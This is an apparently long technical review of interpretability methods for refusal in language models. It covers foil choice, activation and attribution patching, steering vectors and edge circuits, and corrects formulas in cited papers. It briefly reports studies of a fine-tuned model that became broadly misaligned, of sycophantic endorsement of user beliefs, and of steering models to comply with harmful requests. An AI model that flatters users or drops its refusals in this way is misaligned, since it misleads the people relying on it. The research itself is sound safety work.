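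Cheng and colleagues combined these methods into one dataset. They took 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts and let the unmodified model refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones. They then added the instructed refusals and the steered compliant answers, and removed by hand every case where a response did not show the intended behaviour. They used this dataset to train two more steering vectors.

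The patching experiments used only greedy answers, generated with and without steering on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts. They included only the prompts where steering flipped the model's behaviour. With the averaged steering vector, 80 harmful and 99 harmless prompts remained for Gemma 2 2B, 83 and 97 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 79 and 100 for Qwen 3 8B. About a fifth of the harmful prompts were therefore excluded, possibly including the ones the models refuse most firmly.

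Steered texts can also give reasons that do not fit the request. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered a model towards refusal and asked for a speech promoting peace, the model called peace a noble goal but declined because the speech might seem to promote violence. A foil like this mentions violence as well as refusing, and a patch could raise the likelihood of either part.

A person or another model can also write the foil. Chaudhury, for example, took both responses from a set that human raters had compared. A researcher who writes both responses can match their length, subject and opening words. But the foil then has its author's style, so the model being studied may give it a low likelihood for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

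The easiest foil to write is a short stock opening, such as "Sure, here is how to". It works for many requests and doesn't need to mention their subject. But it is only one way to begin, so the score won't detect a patch that makes the model comply by starting directly with a numbered list.

### The foil fixes the question

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and the model refuses. The foil could be plain instructions, a deflection ("A locksmith can help you with that") or instructions with a warning ("Only do this if the car is yours").

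In the invented example below, one attention head affects whether the reply gives the method, and another affects whether it expresses doubt about who owns the car. The table shows how patching each head changes the log-likelihood of each reply, in nats.

| Patched head | Refusal | Plain instructions | Deflection | Instructions with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the method or not | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
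| Expresses doubt or not | −2 | +1 | +1 | −2 |

Subtracting the refusal's change from the foil's change gives the patch effects:

| Patched head | Rather than comply | Rather than deflect | Rather than comply with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the method or not | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Expresses doubt or not | +3 | +3 | 0 |

When the foil is plain instructions, both heads have an effect. The method head has no effect when the foil is a deflection, because neither the refusal nor the deflection gives the method. The doubt head has no effect when the foil is instructions with a warning, because the refusal and the foil both express doubt. All three results are correct, since each compares the refusal with a different foil.

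Scores for two foils $g$ and $d$ are easy to compare if the fact is the same. Write $\Delta S(y)$ for the change a patch makes to the log-likelihood of a reply $y$. The fact then cancels:

$$E_g - E_d = \Delta S(g) - \Delta S(d).$$

The difference between the two scores is itself a patch effect, with $d$ as the fact and $g$ as the foil.

Yin and Neubig provide good evidence for this dependence for single words. They took common words as facts, paired each with 10,000 possible foils, and grouped the foils by which input words GPT-2 relied on to rule them out. For "black", one group consisted mostly of colours and another of words like "Asian", "Italian" and "European". GPT-2 therefore used different parts of the input to choose "black" depending on the foil.

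For refusals, the closest evidence comes from Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge, such as when a question is about something fictional. For each kind, they subtracted the average activations on similar answerable prompts from those on the refused prompts. The two directions were closely aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the best-matching layer in six models. The parts specific to each kind separated clearly only in the last layers. There, the shared direction favoured words like "sorry" over "sure", and the difference between the two directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

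This suggests that the choice of foil could determine which layers appear important. If the fact is a refusal on safety grounds and the foil is compliance, patching should find components that both kinds of refusal share. If the foil is instead "I have no information about that", the shared part should largely cancel, leaving components in the last layers. These are predictions, because Son and colleagues compared activations at the end of the prompt and did not score forced responses.

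A claim that some head explains "why the model refused" therefore omits the foil, the alternative response that the refusal is compared with. Jacovi and colleagues warn that readers tend to supply their own foil, which may differ from the one the explanation is based on. Publishing examples of the foil texts avoids this misunderstanding.

### Topic leakage

In the flower and bomb example, the base run uses the flower prompt. The model's gardening advice is the fact, and its refusal of the bomb request, such as "I can't help you plant a bomb", is the foil. This refusal is unlikely after the flower prompt, both because the request is harmless and because nobody has mentioned a bomb.

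Suppose one attention head only copies the object named in the prompt into the reply. Patching it from the bomb run might raise the log-probability of "bomb" in the forced refusal from −12 to −5. The foil gains 7 nats, although "I can't help you" is no more likely than before. The fact also loses likelihood, because words like "flower" and "soil" become less probable throughout the advice. The head could have the largest effect in the model even if it plays no role in refusing.

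A refusal that names no subject, such as "I can't help with that", stops the leak through the foil but not through the fact. The fact is about flowers, so a patch that carries the subject still lowers the fact's likelihood and moves the margin towards the foil.

Using many pairs does not remove the problem either. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use 50 refusal pairs that each swap a different word, so a head that responds only to bombs would matter in few of them. But a head that copies whatever object the prompt names could score highly in all 50. The researchers assume that a single variable, whether the request is harmful, determines the response, and note that other causal diagrams are possible. In these pairs, the subject changes whenever the harmfulness does, so a diagram with the subject as its only variable would fit equally well. Their verse pairs avoid this because they keep the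 question the same and change only the instruction about style.

The subject can also be part of the explanation. A model has to recognise "bomb" in order to refuse, so a head that passes the word to components that assess harm helps explain the refusal, whereas a head that passes it straight to the output does not. The score for the whole response adds both effects together, but the log-probabilities of individual tokens can help separate them. If most of the foil's gain is at "bomb", the patch is probably carrying the subject, and if most of it is at "can't", the patch has changed something about refusing.

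### Keeping subject and behaviour apart

The simplest remedy is a foil on the same subject as the fact. For the flower request, this could be the refusal the model gives when told to treat the question as dangerous. Both texts then mention flowers, so a patch that makes words about flowers less likely lowers the likelihood of both. The two drops rarely cancel completely, because gardening advice mentions flowers far more often than a short refusal does.

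Researchers can keep the change small when they have to change the prompt. Son and colleagues built sets of four prompts on a common topic and in a common format. Each set has one prompt that calls for a refusal on safety grounds, one that calls for a refusal for lack of knowledge, and an answerable version of each. One template asks "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", and the prompts differ mainly in the target. Of the 384 initial pairs of refusal prompts, 269 had suitable answerable versions, and the researchers kept the 213 sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. Changing the target still changes the subject a little, but much less than changing a flower to a bomb.

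#### Several foils for one prompt

A single compliant answer is one of many that the model could give. Miller makes a similar point about Elizabeth and the door: "not opening the door" names a whole class of foils. Scoring several foils reduces the influence of any one text's wording. There are two natural ways to combine $K$ of them:

$$S_{\text{any}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{S(g_k)}, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S(g_k).$$

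$S_{\text{any}}$ is the log-probability that the model writes one of the listed foils, provided that every foil includes its end-of-turn token. The most likely foil dominates this score. If two foils have log-likelihoods of −10 and −20, a patch that raises the second by 5 nats changes $S_{\text{any}}$ by less than 0.01 but changes the mean by 2.5. The mean is better for checking whether an effect holds across wordings. Neither score helps with topic leakage if every foil mentions a bomb.

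#### Foils crossed between prompts

The most informative remedy is to score both behaviours on both subjects. Let $C_f$ and $R_f$ be a compliant answer and a refusal about the flower, and let $C_b$ and $R_b$ be the same for the bomb. A researcher forces all four texts after the flower prompt, with and without the patch, and computes

$$\text{behaviour} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Delta S(R_f) + \Delta S(R_b) - \Delta S(C_f) - \Delta S(C_b)\bigr],$$

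$$\text{subject} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Delta S(C_b) + \Delta S(R_b) - \Delta S(C_f) - \Delta S(R_f)\bigr].$$

The sum of the two is $\Delta S(R_b) - \Delta S(C_f)$. This is exactly the ordinary patch effect when the fact is the gardening advice and the foil is the bomb refusal. The ordinary score therefore cannot distinguish the two patches in this invented example:

| Patch | $C_f$ | $R_f$ | $C_b$ | $R_b$ | Ordinary effect | Behaviour | Subject |
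|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries only the subject | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Carries only the behaviour | −3 | +3 | −3 | +3 | +6 | +6 | 0 |

Real texts separate subject from behaviour less neatly. Suppose a patch carries only the subject, but the bomb texts gain more than the flower texts lose, and the compliant answers, which are longer, change more than the refusals on the same subject, with changes of −2 for $C_f$, −1 for $R_f$, +8 for $C_b$ and +3 for $R_b$. The behaviour score is then −2, as though the patch made refusal less likely. Matching the texts for length and for the number of subject words reduces this error.

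The model writes two of the four texts on its own. The other two are the kinds Cheng and colleagues made by instruction and by steering. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so a researcher would have to make all four texts for each matched pair.

A researcher who would rather not produce bomb instructions can cross only the refusals, keeping the bomb run as the donor and using a refusal of a third request, such as one for stolen card numbers, as the foil. If the foil still gains likelihood, the patch must be doing more than making the word "bomb" more likely. The fact's loss of likelihood still needs a separate check.

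The donor can change in the same way. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies how models pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. One of its controls uses a donor prompt with the same rule but entirely different tokens. If the patch still works, the effect must come from something other than the particular tokens. For refusal, the equivalent control would be a donor run on a different harmful request.

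### Choosing the donor separately from the foil

In the flower example, the foil and the donor activations both come from the bomb prompt, but this is not necessary.

For example, the foil could be the refusal the model writes when instructed to refuse the flower request, with the bomb run as the donor. A positive effect then means that activations from a harmful request make the model more likely to refuse a harmless one. If the donor is instead the run with that instruction, a positive effect may only show how the model obeys it.

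Recognising a request as harmful and refusing it can be different mechanisms. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) steered harmless prompts along two directions, one for whether the model represents a request as harmful and one for refusal. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, with these peaks at different layers. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction worked much less well than the refusal direction. Patching from a harmful prompt could therefore point to components that recognise harm, even if the foil contains only a refusal.

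An instruction also adds tokens, so the two prompts no longer line up position by position. When no minimal change to the prompt produces the foil behaviour, a researcher can take the donor activations from a steered run, use average activations, or set the activations to zero.

#### A steered run

Cheng and colleagues ran the same prompt with and without the steering vector and used the steered run as the donor. Because the prompt is the same, every position lines up and the donor run introduces no new subject. A positive effect means that a component passes on the steering vector's influence, but it does not show that the component causes refusals without steering. Components before the steering layer cannot show any effect, because their activations are the same in both runs.

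The vector itself can still introduce differences in topic. Cheng and colleagues computed theirs from harmful and harmless prompts taken from different datasets, so it may encode differences in topic and style as well as refusal.

Here too, the choice of foil affects which components rank highest. In their main arrangement, the forced text is the steered model's own greedy answer, so every token is the donor's first choice, and the top-ranked components are those that help to reproduce that particular answer. They also ran the reverse, forcing the unsteered answer and copying unsteered activations into the steered run, which measures movement away from the steered behaviour.

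#### An average

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steer models by overwriting a head's activation with its average over all contrasting prompts, multiplied by a chosen factor. The unscaled average can also serve as a donor. Averaging over requests about bombs, poisons and forgeries weakens what is specific to each subject and keeps what the requests have in common, which may include harmfulness, refusal and any shared wording. A positive effect means that this common part is enough to move the model towards the foil.

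If the average instead covers ordinary prompts of many kinds, the patch removes what distinguishes the current prompt from a typical one, and a positive effect means the model's preference for the fact depended on that information. Either average may be a state the model never reaches on a real prompt.

#### Zero

Setting a head's output to zero, called a *knockout*, requires no second prompt. A positive effect means that the head supported the fact over the foil. Like other necessity tests, a knockout can miss a head that has a backup.

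Knockout can also miss heads that would produce the foil if they were active. When the base prompt is harmless, a head that triggers refusals may contribute almost nothing, so removing it changes little. Patching in activations from a run on a bomb prompt, where the same head could be active, could reveal its effect. This may partly explain why, in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' steering tests, heads chosen by knockout did no better on average than heads chosen at random.

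## Ranking attention heads by two forced responses

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wanted to steer models, so they collected their paired responses to find the few attention heads through which a one-word change in the prompt turns prose into verse, praise into criticism or help into refusal. They call the method *Generative Causal Mediation*. In causal analysis, a *mediator* is a variable that passes on the influence of a cause. Here the cause is the change in the prompt, and a head is a mediator to the extent that it passes the effect of this change on to the response.

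### From fifty prompt pairs to a ranking

For verse, the procedure works as follows.

1. Take the 50 pairs of prose and verse prompts.
2. Let the model answer both prompts greedily, for about 128 tokens. The prose answer is the fact and the verse answer is the foil.
3. Run the verse prompt and store the output of every attention head. This is the donor run.
4. Run the prose prompt with one head's output replaced by the stored one. Force both answers under this patch and record their log-likelihoods.
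5. Subtract the fact's log-likelihood from the foil's and combine the results over the 50 pairs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every head in every layer, sort the heads by score, and steer the top few per cent.

Step 4 takes a lot of computation. With 1,600 heads, 50 pairs and two responses per pair, it requires 160,000 forced responses.

All three tasks test only one direction. For refusal, the base prompt is harmless and the fact is a helpful answer, so the ranking finds heads that can bring about a refusal. An ordinary refusal of a harmful request may depend on different heads. Finding those heads would require patching the other way, from the flower prompt into the bomb prompt.

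The score is also a sum that isn't adjusted for response length, so when the refusal is the shorter response, a head can rise in the ranking merely because patching it slightly worsens the model's predictions for all text.

### A margin in place of an effect

In words, the paper describes the score as the *increase* in the probability of the contrasting response relative to the original one. The printed formula does not contain an increase. For a head $h$, it is

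$$\text{IE}(h) = \log P(g \mid x, \text{patch } h) - \log P(f \mid x, \text{patch } h),$$

which is the margin with the patch in place, $M_{\text{patched}}(h)$. The unpatched margin should come off this figure and does not. *IE* stands for "indirect effect", and researchers normally compute such effects from both runs. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the logits with and without the intervention.

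For the ranking, the omission is harmless. Averaged over the 50 pairs, the printed score is

$$\overline{\text{IE}}(h) = \bar{E}(h) + \bar{M}_{\text{base}},$$

where $\bar{E}(h)$ is the average patch effect and $\bar{M}_{\text{base}}$ the average unpatched margin. No head is patched in the base run, so the second term is the same for all heads, and adding the same number to every score leaves their order alone.

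The scores themselves are another matter. Suppose the average unpatched margin is −150 nats, which is plausible for responses of 128 tokens.

| Head | Average patch effect | Printed score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −144 |
| B | 0 | −150 |
| C | −4 | −154 |

Head A moves the model towards verse, B has no effect, and C moves the model towards prose, but all three printed scores are negative. A reader can't tell from −144 alone whether the head helps or has a large effect. Printed scores also can't be compared across models or tasks, because the unpatched margins differ.

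Subtracting the unpatched margin is certain to preserve the ranking only if the scores are averaged or summed over the same pairs for every head. With medians, subtracting it pair by pair could change the order. A researcher who kept every head with a score above zero would keep none of the three.

### Attribution patching and its sign

Attribution patching replaces those many forced runs with an estimate based on gradients. The gradient of the margin with respect to a head's output shows how fast the margin would change if that output moved slightly in any direction. Multiplying the gradient by the full difference between the donor's output and the base run's output gives an estimate of what the patch would do. In symbols, with $z$ for the head's output,

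$$M(z_{\text{donor}}) \approx M(z_{\text{base}}) + \nabla_z M \cdot (z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{base}}),$$

so the estimated patch effect is

$$\hat{E} = \nabla_z M \cdot (z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which presumably means that the two responses go through the model side by side.

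The formula in the February 2026 version of the paper swaps the last two terms, subtracting the contrasting activation from the original one, which reverses the sign. For example, if a head outputs a single number, 1 in the base run and 3 in the donor run, and the margin rises by 0.5 nats per unit of output, the patch should raise the margin by about 1 nat, but the printed formula gives −1.

Reading the gradient as the one in the donor run doesn't solve the problem. The formula would then estimate the effect of patching a head's output from the base run into the donor run, which lowers the margin for exactly the heads that carry the behaviour. Sorting from highest to lowest would still put those heads at the bottom.

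The order of the terms in the attribution patching formula is probably a misprint. Heads chosen by attribution patching steered the models as well as heads chosen by exact patching, which would be very surprising if the code had picked the heads that push hardest in the wrong direction. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula should still swap the terms. Unlike the printed score for exact patching, the corrected formula estimates a true change in the margin, so readers can interpret its sign and size directly.

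The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the base value and the donor value. If the margin is flat near the base value but rises steeply further on, the estimate is close to zero even though the real effect is large. According to the work that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues cite, estimated and exact effects usually correlate strongly, but less so in the first and last layers.

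### Knockouts

The third variant sets one head's output to zero and scores the same two responses, again without subtracting the unpatched margin. In the verse task, the top-ranked heads are therefore those that had been making the model favor prose.

The researchers then steer these heads towards verse. It is not obvious why this should work, because a head can support prose without being able to produce verse.

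### How well the chosen heads steer

To evaluate a ranking, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the highest-ranked heads and let the model generate text freely. They used three open chat models (SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B) and compared the three variants with two baselines. One baseline picked heads at random. The other ranked heads by the accuracy of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained for each head to predict from its output at the end of a response whether the behaviour is present.

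They steered the selected heads in three ways:

- *Mean steering* overwrites a head's output with its average over the contrasting prompts, multiplied by a factor.
- *Difference-in-means steering* adds the difference between the average outputs on the two kinds of prompt, again multiplied by a factor.
- *ReFT* (representation fine-tuning) trains a small edit to the head's output so that the original prompt produces the contrasting response.

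They tested every combination of three models, three tasks, three steering methods and five ways to choose heads. For each combination, they tried ten factors, from 1 to 10, and twelve shares of heads (each whole per cent from 1 to 10, then 50% and 100%). This made 16,200 experiments with 50 prompts each, so the models wrote 810,000 responses.

There were too many responses for a person to read, so Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged them. A response counted as a success only if it got top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The researchers compared the model's judgements with those of one human annotator, on about 200 examples for each of five kinds of judgement. The model and the annotator agreed in 82% to 95% of cases, and in 84% for refusal. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

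The judge's question also matters. For refusal, the researchers asked the judge whether the steered response expressed more hesitation than the unsteered one. A reply could pass by expressing hesitation and then answering, and the researchers acknowledge that several of their refusals did this.

The table gives average success rates over the 120 settings. The first row also averages over all models, tasks and steering methods.

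| Case | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockout | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SOLAR, verse, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| OLMo, verse, ReFT | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| SOLAR, sycophancy, mean steering | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| SOLAR, verse, mean steering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

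Activation patching and its lower-compute approximation score about equally on average, 0.06 higher than probes and 0.13 higher than random heads. These averages cover a grid that includes many poor settings, so they are far below what the best settings achieve. For example, steering 6% of OLMo's heads by the mean made it refuse 98% of the harmless prompts. The best result for refusal on SOLAR was 64%. But the researchers picked those settings after seeing the results on the same prompts, so the best results somewhat overstate the method's performance.

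In the larger study, knockouts did no better than random heads. The same team's earlier workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025), had instead reported that all of their variants consistently beat the baselines.

#### Where probes won

Choosing heads with probes clearly worked better than patching in some cases. When the researchers used the mean to steer Qwen towards verse, the average success rate was 0.45 with heads chosen by probes and 0.20 with heads chosen by patching. The last two rows of the table show the same reversal on SOLAR.

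All three cases involve mean steering, which multiplies a head's whole output by up to ten. One possible explanation is that success then depends on how much a head's output can be distorted before the text becomes incoherent, which a patch at natural strength doesn't measure. For sycophancy, there is also independent evidence that probes can find good places to steer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering with probes works best in a small subset of middle-layer heads.

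The choice of heads mattered less with ReFT, apparently because a method that trains on the desired responses can work with almost any heads. At least one of the three variants significantly beat the baseline in 94% of 18 comparisons with difference-in-means steering, 78% with mean steering, and 44% with ReFT. In the OLMo verse case with ReFT, random heads beat activation patching by 0.43 to 0.33.

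The overall advantage of patching over probes has a reported p-value of about $10^{-43}$, but this overstates the strength of the evidence. The test treats 3,240 settings as independent, although they come from three models and three sets of 50 prompts, and neighbouring settings differ only in a factor or a percentage. The evidence supports a moderate average advantage that depends on the steering method.

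#### New prompts

The researchers used the same 50 pairs to rank the heads, compute the steering vectors and test the result, so they also tested steering on prompts from other datasets. For this test they used difference-in-means steering with the best variant for each model and task. Success rates ranged from 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

The drop for sycophancy is striking because steering a random 3% of heads was enough for 100% success on the original pairs. In those pairs the user loves or hates a haiku, while in the new prompts experts in language technology state opinions about their field. A vector that makes a model find more fault with a haiku may have little effect on whether it agrees with an expert.

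The refusal result is more encouraging. The new prompts were ordinary harmless requests, so the selected heads probably do more than carry the subjects of the 50 harmful prompts. But the result is weaker evidence about the ranking, because the steering vector averages over all those subjects and might also have worked in other heads. The researchers do not report how probes or random heads performed on the new prompts.

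### Steering every head at once

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried steering by adding the vector at its natural strength to every attention head, without selecting any. On some models and tasks, this worked about as well as adding a scaled-up vector to the selected heads. It also worked on the new prompts, again depending on the model and task.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the variants that selected the fewest heads tended to cause the largest losses, while steering all heads at a factor of 1 caused little loss. This may be because a few heads have to be steered very strongly to change a whole response. Many of the best settings for selected heads used factors between 6 and 10. Steering all heads did sometimes make responses less fluent or less relevant, though not consistently.

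The ranking may therefore be unnecessary for someone who only wants a model to refuse more. The result also weakens steering as a test of the ranking. If pushing every head a little produces the behaviour, producing it by pushing a few heads very hard does not show that those heads were originally responsible for it. The patch measured each head at its natural strength, and a head may do something quite different at ten times that strength.

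### Heads in combination

The heads are ranked by patching them one at a time, but steering changes dozens of them together. Suppose heads A and B each move the margin by 5 nats alone, and by only 5 nats together because they are redundant. Heads C and D have no effect alone but move the margin by 8 nats together. A ranking of single heads would favor A and B, even though C and D have the larger combined effect.

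Such interactions seem to be common. In *Causal Head Gating* (2025), Nam and colleagues found in Llama 3 models that what a head does depends on which other heads are active, and that a model contains several small sets of heads, each sufficient for a task. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues warn of hidden interaction effects when researchers use patching to assign responsibility to one component at a time.

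A direct check of the ranking is to patch the top heads together on pairs not used to produce it. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier yes-or-no answer influences its next answer. It ranks heads by attribution patching on one half of the data, then patches the top ten together on the other half. These ten heads accounted for 106% to 144% of the influence in the three smallest chat models, 41% to 79% in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28% to 40% in models of 70 to 72 billion. Ten random heads never accounted for more than 10%.

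The ranking identified heads that matter, but a handful of them accounted for less and less of the effect as models grew. That study scored single answers, but if the same holds for whole responses, a small set of heads found in a 14-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to how concentrated the behaviour will be in a much larger one.

### Two completions of the same prompt

Attribution patching also works when both responses come from a single prompt. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used it at OpenAI on a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. They looked for prompts that the model sometimes answered acceptably and sometimes didn't, and sampled 35 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable completions.

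They ranked the *latents* of a *sparse autoencoder* instead of attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had about two million latents, far too many to patch one by one.

For each latent they estimated how much a completion's log-loss, the negative of its log-likelihood, would rise if the activation along that latent's direction moved to its average over a wide range of prompts. With $g$ here for the gradient of the loss, $d$ for the direction, $a$ for the activation and $\bar{a}$ for the average, the estimate is

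$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\bigl((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\bigr).$$

The replacement is $\bar{a}$, so the activation changes by $\bar{a} - a$, and the minus sign provides the sign reversal that the formula for heads lacks. The score is the average of $\delta$ over the prompt tokens for the misaligned completion minus the same average for the acceptable one. A high score therefore means removing the latent's contribution would make the misaligned completion less likely relative to the acceptable one.

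This design uses only one prompt, so a change of subject between prompts can't affect the score, as it can with the flower and bomb pairs. The two completions can still differ in other ways, such as tone.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with each of the 100 highest-scoring latents and had GPT-5 grade the results. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. They got the same result in a second study, which used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

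The same latent ranked first in both studies. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. It is most active on heated political argument and is related to words like "outrage" and "unacceptable", so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Provocation may underlie both problems. But the bad completions in both sets may also have been more heated than the good ones, and a score that compares two texts reflects any difference that recurs across pairs.

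### The missing first-token comparison

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that whole responses should be scored because single tokens are inadequate for behaviours like flattery and verse. Their experiments don't test this claim, because they include no baseline that patches heads and scores only the first token of each response. Of their five ways to choose heads, three score whole responses, one uses probes and one is random. The OpenAI study also lacks this baseline.

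Probes measure correlation instead of causation, and they read the head at the end of the response. Because probes differ from patching in both ways, comparing the two methods cannot show which difference matters. When patching outperforms probes, the causal intervention could explain the entire advantage.

For refusal, the first token may well be enough to rank the heads, because models open refusals in only a few ways. Verse is a harder case, but even there the first few words may determine whether the model writes verse, and the rest of the poem might add little but noise to the ranking.

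The comparison would take almost no extra work because the forced runs already contain the log-probability of every token. One could rank the heads again using only the first token of each response, or the first five, then steer the same number of heads and count the successes. If the new ranking did as well, the remaining 120 or so tokens would not have improved the choice of heads. The researchers leave this open, and end by inviting work on whether single tokens and long responses identify the same places to steer.

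## Scoring each position along one forced response

Cheng and colleagues score every position of a single forced response to learn how a refusal steering vector takes effect inside a model. Scoring each position shows where in the text a patch acts, whereas a score for two whole responses gives only one number per patch.

### Steered and unsteered states

The steered run is the donor and the unsteered run is the base. Both have the same prompt and forced response. In the steered run, the researchers add the vector at one layer, at every position in the prompt and the response.

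At each position, both runs predict the next token after the same text. Let $a_t$ be the steered run's most likely token and $b_t$ the unsteered run's most likely token. The score at that position is

$$m_t = z_{a_t} - z_{b_t}.$$

$m_t$ is at most zero in the unsteered run, because no token scores higher than $b_t$ there, and at least zero in the steered run. Copying a steered activation into the unsteered run has a positive effect if it raises $m_t$.

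Raw logits are safe here, because $a_t$ and $b_t$ always follow the same text and the normaliser therefore cancels at every position.

In the main setup, the forced text is the steered model's greedy response, so $a_t$ is always the next token of that text. The made-up example below uses a request that the unsteered model would refuse.

| Forced text so far | Steered model's choice | Unsteered model's choice | Counted? |
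|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Sure | I | yes |
| Sure | , | , | no |
| Sure, | here | I | yes |
| Sure, here | are | are | no |
| Sure, here are | the | some | yes |
| Sure, here are the | steps | steps | no |

Where both models choose the same token, the score is a logit minus itself, so it is zero whatever the patch does. Cheng and colleagues mask these positions and average the patch effects over the rest, which make up about a quarter of all positions on Gemma 2 2B.

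### A new pair of tokens at each position

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compare the same two texts throughout, and each word of the refusal follows the refusal's earlier words. This experiment has only one text, the forced response. At each position, it uses a new pair of single tokens, a fact and a foil, picked given the forced text so far.

After a compliant opening, the alternative to the forced token isn't necessarily part of a refusal. In the example, the first counted position contrasts complying with refusing. At the third, the unsteered model may still favor a token that turns back towards a refusal. By the fifth, "the" and "some" both continue a compliant answer.

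The average therefore identifies components that turn the unsteered model's next word into the steered model's next word. Some of these components may determine whether the model refuses or complies, while others may affect only phrasing. If the steering vector also makes the model more formal, components that contribute to formality could rank highly. Measuring effects at each position separately, or only at positions where the unsteered model's next word clearly begins a refusal, would help to distinguish the components that affect refusal from those that affect only phrasing.

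The method avoids several problems with whole responses. It uses only one response, so nobody has to write a foil that might differ from it in length or subject. But masking discards changes in confidence. If steering raises the probability of "steps" from 40% to 99%, the position adds nothing to the score, because "steps" was already the unsteered model's first choice.

### Estimating the effect of each connection

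Cheng and colleagues rank *edges*, the connections from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Each component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream, so an experimenter can change what one attention head contributes to one MLP while every other component still reads the head's original output.

Patching over a hundred thousand edges one at a time would be very slow, so the researchers use *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced this method for cases where the gradient at the starting point is misleading. EAP-IG averages gradients taken at several points between the two states.

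In Cheng and colleagues' version, the points are runs with the steering vector at ten partial strengths. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\hat{E}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{10}.$$

Here $u$ is the component's output, $\partial m / \partial v$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of $v$, and $s_i$ is the steering strength, which runs from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1.

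The choice of points matters. For example, if the score rises as $10s^2$ when the strength $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the true change is 10 and the gradient at each point is $20s$.

- One gradient at $s = 0$ gives an estimate of 0.
- Ten gradients at 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 have an average of 11.
- Ten gradients at the midpoints have an average of 10, which is correct.

Hanna and colleagues usually used five evenly spaced points, like those in the second case. Cheng and colleagues chose midpoints because the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation.

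The result is still an approximation for most edges, because a component's output may not change evenly as the steering gets stronger. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching scores on each of six simple tasks with GPT-2 small. But the errors in individual scores were large, and not consistently smaller than with a single gradient. EAP-IG did better than a single gradient mainly at identifying the few most important edges.

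### Forcing the unsteered response

In the reverse arrangement, Cheng and colleagues force the unsteered response and patch unsteered activations into the steered run. The score is then the logit of the unsteered model's token minus the logit of the steered model's token.

With exact patching, one direction would test sufficiency and the other necessity. The gradient estimate loses this distinction. Reversing the direction flips the signs of both the activation difference and the score, so the two changes cancel. The ten midpoint strengths are also the same, in the opposite order. If the forced text stayed the same, each edge would get the same estimate in both directions.

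The reversal therefore adds comparisons along a different text. For a harmful request, the main arrangement collects comparisons along a compliant answer, and the reversed one collects them along a refusal. Cheng and colleagues used both arrangements for harmful and harmless prompts, then pooled the four resulting sets of comparisons to rank the edges. They also ranked the edges with each set separately. The results were mostly good, sometimes better than with the pooled data, but no single set was consistently best.

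### How much of the model carries the steering

Cheng and colleagues then look for a small set of edges, called a *circuit*, that passes on most of the steering. They take the highest-ranked edges, discard any that aren't on a path from the steering layer to the output, and add more until the circuit has the desired size.

To test the circuit, they steer the model but reset every edge outside the circuit to its unsteered value. *Faithfulness* is the share of the steering effect that remains:

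$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

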